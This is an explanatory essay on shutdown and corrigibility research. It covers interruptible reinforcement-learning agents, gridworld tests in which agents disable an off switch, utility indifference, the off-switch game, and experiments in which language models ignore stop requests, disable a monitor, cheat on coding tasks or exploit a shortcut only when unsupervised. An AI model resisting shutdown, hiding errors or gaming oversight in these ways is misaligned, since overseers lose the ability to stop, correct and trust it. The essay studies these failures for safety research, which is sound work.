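Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a warehouse, and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward in the long run. Later rewards usually count for less because they are multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.5, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.5 at the next step and 0.25 at the one after, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 2.

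Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), imagine a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time. If it rains while the robot is outside, someone switches it off and carries it in, and the robot earns nothing. Ignoring the walk to the door, carrying boxes earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort.

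The owners set the rewards correctly, since they wanted the robot to carry boxes. But the robot learned from their interventions as if they were part of the job, like a slope or a heavy door. In this example, the owners lose only some work, but the same process would also favour blocking the off switch if the robot ever happened to find a way.

Turning off learning during interruptions may not stop an agent from learning to avoid them. If an interruption ends the trial, the agent still collects less reward in that trial than in others. Riedl and Harrison (*Enter the Matrix*, 2017) therefore propose that an interrupted agent continue in a simulation, where it keeps earning reward while people deal with the real machine. The simulation must be close enough to reality that the agent learns nothing false from it.

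### An interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong avoid the need for a simulation by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, instead of an event in its environment. To the learning algorithm, it looks as if the robot chose to stop. Their scheme has three parts:

- an initiation function I, which is 1 when the situation calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed a red button, and 0 when it does not (values in between are possible);
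- a probability θ that the agent responds to the call;
- an interruption policy π_INT, such as "stand still" or "go back to the door".

If π is the agent's own policy, its actual behaviour is

INT(π) = θI × π_INT + (1 − θI) × π

When I is 0, the agent follows its own policy. When I is 1 and θ is 0.9, it follows the interruption policy nine times out of ten.

If people stopped the robot every time it reached the door, it would never learn what carrying boxes is worth. θ, the probability that pressing the red button stops the robot, therefore starts below 1 and rises towards it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one sufficient schedule is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the robot ignores one press in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. That would be unacceptable for an emergency stop near people.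 But such schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so θ could probably rise faster in ordinary use.

Safe interruptibility compares two values at each time t. Both assume that the interruptions have just ended for good. V_best is the discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from then on, and V_learned is what the agent's own policy would collect. The agent is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and interruption policy, some schedule with θ rising to 1 gives

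V_best − V_learned → 0 as t → ∞

The interruptions can continue, but their influence on what the agent has learned must fade. MIRI, a research institute that works on AI alignment, writes that the agent should act "as though it will never experience any further interruptions". The warehouse robot would go out, let someone carry it in from the rain, and go out again. MIRI describes this behavior as one part of corrigibility.

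### Why an optimal agent avoids interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong prove that an agent which maximises its reward with interruptions counted in is not safely interruptible in general. Their counterexample has two places. In the first, action *a* earns 1 and takes the agent to the second place, where repeating *a* earns 1 at every step. Action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves the agent in the first place. People interrupt the agent only in the second place, by making it take *b* there, which earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, the values are:

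| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| always *a*, no interruptions | 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 |
| always *a*, θ at least 0.5 | less than 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75 |
| always *b* | 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 |

In the middle row, the first step earns 1. The second earns at most 0.5 on average, which discounting reduces to 0.25. Even if nobody interrupted the agent after that, the remaining steps would add only 0.5.

So the agent chooses *b* and never enters the place where people could interrupt it. Even if they stopped interrupting it entirely, it would keep losing 0.2 by staying away.

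### Two update rules

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step they move one entry part of the way towards a target. If the agent received reward *r* and is now in state *s′*, the targets are

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning uses the highest estimate for the new state, whatever the agent does there, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent takes next. Q-learning can therefore learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another, so researchers call it off-policy. They call Sarsa on-policy because it learns the value of the policy the agent is following.

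Suppose the agent in the counterexample has already learned the correct values without interruptions. Action *a* is worth 2 in the second place, and *b* is worth 1 there because it earns nothing now but lets the agent resume earning afterwards. People then begin to interrupt the agent in the second place half the time. After the agent takes *a* in the first place, Q-learning's target is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, with or without an interruption. Sarsa's target is also 2 without an interruption, but falls to 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 with one. Sarsa's average target is therefore 1.75, which is below its estimate for *b* in the first place, 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the agent begins to avoid the second place. As it repeats *b*, that estimate falls towards 1.8, which is still above 1.75.

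A small change fixes Sarsa. When an interruption forces the robot's next action, the robot still obeys, but the modified algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, draws an action from the agent's own policy and uses that action's estimated value in the update target.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A robot that can fall down a stairwell and break violates these assumptions. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't cover the robot's behavior in its first month.

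Both proofs also assume that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Many real agents rely on a memory of earlier steps. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) covers drones whose navigation software keeps one.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove that a much more capable agent, an ideal learner too powerful to run on any real computer, can be safely interruptible in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. The result only requires the agent's average loss over time to approach zero. So great capability doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. However, Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that their approach excludes the agent and the shutdown signal from the states the agent learns about. In a real warehouse, the robot and the wire to its off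 switch are both part of the environment.

Indifference is also weaker protection than it sounds. A Q-learning robot has no reason to take a detour to cut the wire, but if the shortest route to the boxes ran through the wire, it would have nothing to gain by going around it.

Scheduled interruptions need a different approach. If the owners switch the robot off at two every morning, they want it to put down its load first, but a robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it might pick up a pallet at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong leave this problem open. The orderly stops described for software agents handle it outside the learning algorithm.

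### Ignoring interruptions and ignoring damage

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested the theory on neural networks. Their agent has to cross a small grid, gaining 50 points for reaching the goal and losing 1 for each step. One cell on the direct route interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends, after 100 steps. A button off this route disables the interruption. The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test. The direct route therefore scores 42 or −100, an average of −29, while the detour always scores 38.

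An agent called A2C learned to press the button. It uses a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not press the button, but only after the researchers changed its code to record the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent proposed.

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether learning is on-policy or off-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this was not quite right. They tested two versions of Sarsa, both on-policy. "Virtual" Sarsa, like Safe-Sarsa, uses the next action the agent's own policy would choose, while "empirical" Sarsa uses the action actually taken. They also tested an evolution strategy, which varies whole policies and keeps those that collect the most reward.

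| Algorithm | Learns as if its chosen actions always happened | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | yes | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | yes | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | no | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | no | yes | no |

The last column comes from a second grid, in which a flask of whisky gives a small immediate reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. The algorithms that ignored interruptions also ignored this effect. They planned as if they would walk straight to the goal after drinking, but then moved erratically.

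A warehouse robot with a worn motor, like one that is interrupted, may do something other than what its policy chose, but its owners would like it to respond to the wear by learning to drive more carefully. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can keep an agent from avoiding interruptions and still let it adapt to damage if the algorithm treats interruptions as changes to the agent's actions and damage as part of its environment. Designers then have to tell interruptions from damage, which is difficult when a fault is silent.

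An agent's failure to account for supervision can also be useful. In another experiment by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning exploited the flaw both in simulation and in reality, so the supervisor caught it every time. The evolution strategy behaved properly in simulation and exploited the flaw only in reality, which earned the most reward available. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning's behavior because it makes the flaw obvious.

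### Interruptions among several agents

When several agents learn together, one may learn to prevent people from interrupting another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both earn reward for speed and lose a little for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Adam doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him, and the penalty for following closely is smaller than the reward lost by slowing down, so Bob's car learns to stay close. When it snows, Adam can't brake without risking a collision, even though his brakes work.

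The 2016 definition compares an agent with the best possible policy. In a group, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and groups often never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility by how the agents learn at each step. The agents must keep trying every action in every state. The probability of each possible update, given the current estimates, the state and the action, must also not depend on θ.

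Agents that record everyone's actions can meet this condition with Q-learning. Bob's car would keep separate estimates for speeding up while Adam's car brakes and for speeding up while it doesn't. Adam's braking then affects which estimate the car updates, but not the result of the update. The drawback is that the table of estimates can get very large. With ten robots and four actions per robot, it has 4¹⁰, or about a million, entries for every state.

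Interruptions distort what agents learn when they record only their own actions, even in simple games. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. The second agent chooses 0 half the time, so choosing 0 earns the first agent 0.5 points on average. If an operator makes the second agent choose 1 in half of the rounds, that average falls to 0.25. The first agent then learns that 0 is a poor choice, but only because of the interruptions.

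El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signaling to every agent when any of them is interrupted, and discarding those steps before learning. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that discarding experience can introduce its own bias. Suppose an operator stops a robot whenever it skids on ice, and the software deletes the skid along with the stop. The remaining data contain no skids, so the robot learns that ice is safe. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this bias does not arise if interruptions depend only on the state and the actions, not on the outcome of the discarded step. In the example, the software should keep the skid and delete only the steps the operator controlled.

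Even then, interruptions can make some updates more frequent than others. If a group of agents could settle into several stable patterns, interruptions may still influence which one it reaches.

### When a third party interferes

*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) adds an attacker who feeds the agent false observations. In its example, a self-driving car receives traffic reports by radio and always takes the fastest route. The attacker reports fake jams on the main roads, so the car turns down a forest track into an ambush. An off switch may not help, since the attacker can choose a place where nobody can interrupt the car.

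Orseau and Armstrong's agents gradually stop exploring until they always take their highest-rated action, which makes them easy to predict. Åslund and colleagues would have an agent keep taking other actions occasionally, even after training. Suppose false observations trap an agent in a state that it can leave only by taking its second-highest-rated action. If it takes that action on 5 per cent of steps, it has a 64 per cent chance of escaping within 20 steps, whereas an agent that always takes its highest-rated action never escapes. The drawback is that the exploring agent also takes its second-highest-rated action on 5 per cent of steps when there is no fault.

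So the designer has to balance the chance that the agent follows the best policy against the chance that it escapes a trap. Åslund and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the harm. The agent should stop trying actions it has learned are dangerous, such as driving off a cliff, and should always obey interruptions once training is complete. Their proofs again rely on a finite table of estimates, and the first safeguard works only if the dangerous actions have very low rewards.

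### Language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, but they commonly use methods closer to A2C than to Q-learning. In GRPO, for example, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Like the evolution strategy, GRPO learns from the reward that attempts actually collect. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible, so their proofs give little reassurance about language models trained this way.

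Suppose a company trains its invoice agent this way, and staff halt an attempt whenever the agent reports a suspicious invoice. Halted attempts score zero. If the agent doesn't report the invoice, the attempt runs to the end and scores higher, so the agent learns not to report suspicious invoices.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop mechanisms that operate outside an agent's reasoning loop, such as a control in the harness. But training could still reward attempts that never trigger them. The company training the agent could leave halted attempts out of the training data, but people usually halt an attempt because of a mistake the agent made earlier, and discarding the whole attempt would also remove that mistake from the data.

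Direct tests are scarce. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the off-switch grid without explaining its rules or purpose. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the safety measure, close to the maximum, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect. When the cell froze it, it wrote that the object "must have been picked up". GPT-4.1-mini scored −45.9, which suggests that it seldom reached the goal. Neither score is much evidence of whether the models would avoid interruption if they understood it.

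Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with GRPO on four other grids. One has a shortcut that reduces the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The largest model trained on it, with 14 billion weights, reached a visible reward of about 40 but scored only about 25 on the measure of what the designers wanted, because it used the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. This makes it plausible that GRPO would also teach a model to disable an off switch, but they did not train models on the off-switch grid.

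Hudson proposes changing the reward instead of the algorithm. The agent can refuse a stop without penalty. Training rewards each action with the value it would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus δ if the agent accepts. In the off-switch grid, the direct route is worth 42 to an agent that refuses stops, and the detour to the button is worth 38. Accepting a stop on the direct route therefore earns 42 + δ, more than any other choice, so the button has no advantage. The method requires an agent that considers only this immediate reward, and good estimates of what would have happened after a refusal.

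Hudson designed a harder version of the grid, in which the agent should accept stops from an official channel but disable an unofficial one. Standard training almost never produced this behaviour, even with extra reward for accepted stops, but the modified reward usually did.

Hudson tested the idea on language models only through their instructions. Three models worked on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, under a monitor that would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time, but this fell to 1 per cent when their instructions described the modified goal. They still cheated in 92 per cent of cases, so accepting shutdown did not make them more honest. The effect of training a language model on the modified reward has not yet been tested.

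Language models can also resist being stopped without learning to from earlier interruptions, because they can read a shutdown request and reason about it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests into records of agents at work and found that one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, resisted in up to 11.7 per cent of cases.

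## Would a capable AI system accept being suspended for repair?

Suppose a company tells its invoice agent to get 40 invoices paid by Friday. The agent can report that some payments look wrong, in which case the manager will probably suspend it, or it can keep quiet and carry on. If it aims only to get invoices paid, keeping quiet is the better plan, because a suspended agent pays fewer of them.

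Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to resist being suspended. Simple programs never resist, because they cannot consider disabling a switch or misleading the person in charge.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) summarises the best-known mathematical version of the argument, by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In many environments where someone can switch an agent off, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open, and an agent that is off has no options. But this is a majority of all the reward functions that fit the mathematics, including many that no developer would use in training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can infer little about how the actual agent will behave from what most variants of its goals would favour.

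Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to narrow the gap by considering only goals that fit an agent's training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that they treat all such goals as equally likely, as if training taught an agent nothing about new situations. An agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would then be as likely as not to steal an albino garden snake. Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes could be one of them. The argument therefore shows that a goal-directed agent has a reason to avoid suspension, but other reasons may outweigh it.

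### Four marks of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. They list four marks:

- it tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- it tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report that they are broken;
- it preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it rewrites itself or builds other agents.

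To meet the third mark, a system must do more than not resist being stopped. If the wire behind a warehouse robot's stop button comes loose, nobody will notice until someone presses the button in an emergency. A safely interruptible robot has no reason to report the loose wire, because it has learned to act as if nobody will interrupt it. A corrigible robot would fix the wire or tell someone about it.

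Soares and colleagues think that penalising deception and tampering is the wrong way to get these marks, because the agent would still have an incentive to mislead people and would search for ways to do so that the penalties don't cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build an agent that never has that incentive.

### Why balancing two goals falls short

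Their attempt gives the agent one score for normal work and another for shutting down after someone presses a button. The second score is hard to set. Suppose finishing the invoices is worth 10 to the agent, and the manager presses the button half the time. With some effort, which reduces the value of finishing to 9, the agent can either hide its mistakes and cut the chance of a press to 10 per cent, or misbehave and raise it to 90 per cent.

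| Value of shutting down | Work normally | Hide mistakes | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If shutting down is worth too little, the agent hides its mistakes, and if it is worth too much, the agent provokes the manager into shutting it down. It works normally only when shutting down and continuing are worth about the same. But the value of continuing changes as the agent works. If it discovers that it can pay twice as many invoices, a shutdown worth 10 is no longer enough to keep it from hiding mistakes.

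Soares and colleagues therefore analyse a method called utility indifference, which recalculates the balance for each action *a*. If someone presses the button, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a compensation of

f(*a*) = E[normal score | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown score | press, *a*]

where E is the average the agent expects. The first term pays the agent what it would have expected from carrying on, and the second cancels what it expected from shutting down. The agent then expects the same total with or without a press, so it won't pay even a small cost to change the chance of one. It also still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the compensation doesn't depend on what it does afterwards.

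Compensation does not meet the fourth criterion. Suppose the agent writes a helper program to send payments, and one extra minute of work would make the helper stop when someone presses the shutdown button. If the helper keeps paying after the button is pressed, the agent's shutdown score falls, but its compensation rises by the same amount. The agent therefore loses nothing by skipping the extra work, however much damage the helper could do.

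The method also gives the agent a reason to have its button pressed after bad luck, because it values each action as if nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the agent values the plan at 10. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press the button. Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve this problem. They are less hopeful about the problem with the helper program, because the compensation itself causes it.

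Even a perfect balance would not settle what "shut down" should mean. An agent on a single computer can save its state to disk and turn off the power. If an agent is running heavy machinery on a building site, an immediate halt may endanger people nearby, but dismantling unsafe work first could keep parts of the agent active for days.

### The off-switch game

With utility indifference, the agent has no reason to care whether the person pressing the button is right. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the press as evidence. The robot's goal is to do whatever is good for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide.

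Suppose the robot thinks a plan is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to someone who always judges correctly, only good plans go ahead, so deferring is worth 0.6 on average.

Now suppose the person judges wrongly at a rate *e*, blocking some good plans and allowing some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

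0.6(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e* = 0.6 − *e*

This is more than 0.2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. At an error rate of 45 per cent, the person is still right more than half the time, but the robot does better by going ahead without asking.

If the robot assigns a probability *p* of at least 0.5 to its plan being good, and the person errs with probability *e*, acting is worth 2*p* − 1 and deferring is worth *p* − *e*. The robot therefore defers when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the probability it assigns to the plan being bad. At 90 per cent confidence, it defers only to someone who errs less than 10 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent confidence, less than 1 per cent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

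A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But the same reasoning would lead a robot to ignore a competent adult if it became confident enough in its plans, and a capable robot would probably become more confident as it learned.

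Doubt also helps only if it extends to the goal itself. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would be willing to learn which. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal.

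### When the broken part makes the decision

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot whose beliefs are faulty. Suppose a bug makes the robot certain that a plan is worth +1 when it is really worth −1. It calculates that acting is worth 1 and deferring is worth 1 − *e*, so it sees no gain in deferring. If the person objects, the robot attributes the objection to human error and therefore doesn't defer, even though someone needs to switch it off.

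In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the person and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so that the system treats the possible loss as a gain. The faulty system always takes the risk, whatever the person advises. It therefore causes the loss of 50 in 5 per cent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the system does more harm than good on average. A shutdown button doesn't help if the system can choose whether to obey it.

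Carey then hard-codes the response to the button. The person can now recommend the safe action and shut the system down if it takes the risky one. In the 90 per cent of cases where the system is sound, this yields 1, and in the rest it yields 0, for an average of 0.9.

The stop therefore must not depend on the part that may be broken. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers have verified than on the correctness of everything the system believes. A control in the harness that ends an agent's loop and a robot's speed monitor with its own sensor both follow this principle. However, in another version of the example, the faulty system takes an available route on which the button doesn't work, so a separate stop still needs protection from an agent that plans around it.

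The off-switch game remains useful for ordinary mistakes, when the agent has sound judgement but lacks a fact that the manager knows. A hard-coded stop is for cases where the agent's judgement has failed.

### Later proposals

Utility indifference requires an agent to value stopping and continuing exactly equally. The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes agents that don't compare the two. Such an agent prefers one run over another only when both are the same length.

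Suppose the manager will stop the invoice agent either at noon, when it will have paid 10 invoices, or at six, when it will have paid 30. The chance of a noon stop is 90 per cent. The agent can cut this to 10 per cent by hiding its error log, but it then has time to pay one fewer invoice. An ordinary agent compares the average number of invoices paid, which is 12 if it leaves the log alone and 27 if it hides the log, so it hides the log. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes with the same stopping time. Hiding the log would leave it with 9 invoices instead of 10 at noon, or 29 instead of 30 at six, so it leaves the log alone.

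Thorstad's main objection is that agents of this kind perform worse, which he calls a safety tax. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents to collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button prolonged the game. The agents learned to choose short and long games about equally often. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the longer game offers more coins. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while Thornley's presses it only half the time, however many coins it misses.

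This drawback seems partly unavoidable, since an agent that prolongs its life to collect coins might also do so to pay invoices. Designers can reduce it by counting only an authorised stop signal as the end of a life, so that a robot still has reason to charge its battery and avoid traffic. Another drawback is recklessness. An agent that ignores its chances of being stopped has less reason to avoid actions that would make people stop it.

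Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps five objectives separate and ranks them:

1. wait for a person's approval;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

The weights are spaced so that no gain on the task can outweigh a breach of the four safety objectives. Nayebi proves that an agent with these objectives is corrigible in a single round of a more general off-switch game. He also proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation over many rounds, including rounds in which the agent creates other agents, when the objectives and the planning are slightly inaccurate.

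The main difficulty is building such an agent. Nayebi writes that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, whose developers would first have to teach them each objective accurately. The limit on violations grows with the size of the errors, so a reversed sign in the first objective could make the limit meaningless. The invoice agent would also have to ask about every payment and wait for approval. If an attacker alters the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever misbehave, though checks over a limited number of steps are possible.

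Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, takes the opposite approach and makes shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second. The agent runs inside two nested enclosures, with an off button between them. The designers make the inner enclosure just weak enough that any dangerous ability would let the agent escape and press the button. For example, they could publish a web page and shut the agent down as soon as it visits. An agent that gained unrestricted access to the web would then visit the page before using that access for anything else.

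Conitzer acknowledges that a company whose agent keeps shutting itself down may strengthen the inner enclosure until the valve opens too late, and that designers may fail to anticipate a dangerous ability. Soares and colleagues had already warned that an agent that wants to be off may manipulate people into pressing the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) argues that this problem is not so serious. The valve is also limited as a way to stop an agent for repair. It responds to ability, not to faults, so a weak agent that pays the wrong suppliers would stay inside the enclosure and keep paying them.

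Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, is more optimistic about imperfect designs. He has argued that a roughly corrigible agent would help its overseers find its remaining faults, including faults in its corrigibility, so each repair would make the next one easier. Developers would then only need to start with an agent that is corrigible enough for this process to work.

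The objection is that this works only if the fault leaves the agent willing to be corrected. If the agent exaggerates its progress but reports honestly when asked, people can fix the exaggeration. But if it has learned to hide whatever might lead to a repair, each round of repair may miss the most important fault. Nobody knows how much of the agent's willingness to be corrected must remain for repair to work.

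### In which circumstances must an agent stop?

Thorstad questions whether agents need to accept every shutdown request. He asks for an agent that, in specified circumstances, shuts down on request and does not try to prevent such requests, and that otherwise pursues its goals competently. He also drops the usual ban on an agent causing its own shutdown, because an agent about to do serious harm should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

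Thorstad is mainly concerned with cases where continuing to run would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Many goals would suffer in a catastrophe, so an agent might have its own reasons to stop. An urgent request is also evidence that something is badly wrong. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, who wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Thornley has proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent a shutdown. One of these assumptions is that the agent does not care whether it tampers with the shutdown button, so Thorstad thinks the theorem describes the dog before the command. An agent that respects people's wishes may well care about tampering once someone has asked it to stop.

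This is a fair criticism of arguments that go straight from a general incentive to a catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about repair. An agent has much less reason of its own to comply when a manager suspects a double payment of £840 than when stopping would avert a catastrophe. A faulty agent may also misjudge its circumstances. If the agent decides whether the duty to stop applies, Carey's objection applies again.

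Designers could avoid this by defining the circumstances through facts that a separate device can check, so that the stop doesn't depend on whether the system thinks it is wise. A driverless taxi might have to reach the kerb before it shuts down, and the invoice agent might have up to 30 seconds to record a payment already under way.

Clark doubts that concern for people is enough to make an agent accept suspension. An agent devoted to human welfare would not kill the people who can override it, but it might try to prevent them from ever using that power. If the agent adds up the welfare of 8 billion people, 100 of whom hold the override, reducing the welfare of those 100 to zero would lower its total by only one part in 80 million. Clark's calculation assumes that the agent is sure of its goal and its competence. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to preserve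 their influence.

### A pause, a shutdown or a new goal

Arbital's *Shutdown problem*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, treats avoiding either a halt or a suspension as a strategy that serves many goals, though suspension for repair may seem easier to accept than permanent shutdown. The strength of the incentive to avoid either one depends on how much the agent's goal would lose. Suppose the invoice agent's current goal assigns a value of 10 to getting all the invoices paid.

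| What people do | Effect on the invoices | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent for two hours | all paid, some late | 0.2 |
| Shut it down and give the work to another agent | all paid, more of them late | 1 |
| Shut it down without a replacement | none paid | 10 |
| Give it a new goal that leads it to cancel payments | none paid, earlier payments reversed | more than 10 |

Suppose the agent can reduce the chance of any of these by 40 percentage points, but doing so takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1. The effort is worthwhile only if the loss it might prevent is greater than 2.5. The agent would therefore accept a pause, and even a permanent shutdown if another agent took over, because its goal concerns invoices rather than its own survival.

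The loss from a pause is small only if the agent expects to resume. If there is a chance *q* that the pause becomes permanent and nobody takes over the work, the expected loss is 0.2(1 − *q*) + 10*q*, which exceeds 2.5 once *q* is above about 23 per cent. A reliable record of resuming suspended work would therefore reduce the incentive to resist, as would good checkpoints. A deadline can increase that incentive, because if all the invoices have to be paid within the hour, a two-hour pause is as bad for the agent's goal as a shutdown.

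Repairs that change an agent's goals are the hardest to get it to accept. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent judges a proposed new goal by its current one, so it would see the change as a loss even if it learned that its programmers had always intended the new goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires and, as Clark reports, found a bias towards preserving those desires but none towards survival. This suggests that agents may resist new goals more than they resist being switched off.

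Suppose the agent pays reminders as if they were new bills. If it wants to pay each supplier the right amount but has misunderstood what a reminder is, it has good reason to welcome the repair because correcting the mistake serves its goal. If training has taught it to make as many payments as possible, it understands what reminders are and pays them because each extra payment serves its goal. The manager sees the same double payment in both cases and may not know which repair is needed.

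The manager also cannot make the second repair acceptable by promising to restart the agent unchanged, because the repair is itself a change. If the agent expects people to alter its goal during a pause, it has as much reason to avoid the pause as the alteration. Soares and colleagues also warn that an agent might behave as its programmers wish only until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. If an agent stays calm during routine pauses, that is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a new goal.

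### What current models do when told to stop

These arguments concern agents that consistently pursue a goal, and it is uncertain how well that describes language models. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 150 records of software work, with 50 each from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 and 50 from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. They replayed each record up to some point, inserted a request to stop and observed the model's response. Six kinds of request and ten positions in each record made 63,000 tests. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to notices of a production emergency, a cancelled task or a nearly exhausted budget.

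The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorised operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. In 60.8 per cent of the SWE-chat failures, the check had already confirmed the signature, so doubt about the sender can't explain them all. Other experiments have found that some models resist shutdown in some situations, though clearer instructions often reduce the resistance.

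The models' stated reasons partly fit the argument about goals. On Terminal-Bench, 22.0 per cent of the non-compliant responses put the task first, and on SWE-bench 14.4 per cent cited work that was nearly finished. After a warning about its budget, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A notice that the task had been cancelled produced the least resistance in all three collections, as one would expect if resistance came mainly from pursuing the task. But on SWE-bench about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

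None of the six requests mentioned repair, a later restart or a change of goals, so the rates don't show whether models would accept a pause more readily. The tests also began only after a request had arrived, so a model that had talked its operator out of making a request would have scored perfectly.

The researchers also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid an unauthorised stop request in a file or query result that the model read while working. In the hidden-request tests, the correct response was to carry on.

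| Model | Ignored or refused a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored or refused a genuine request, without it | Obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
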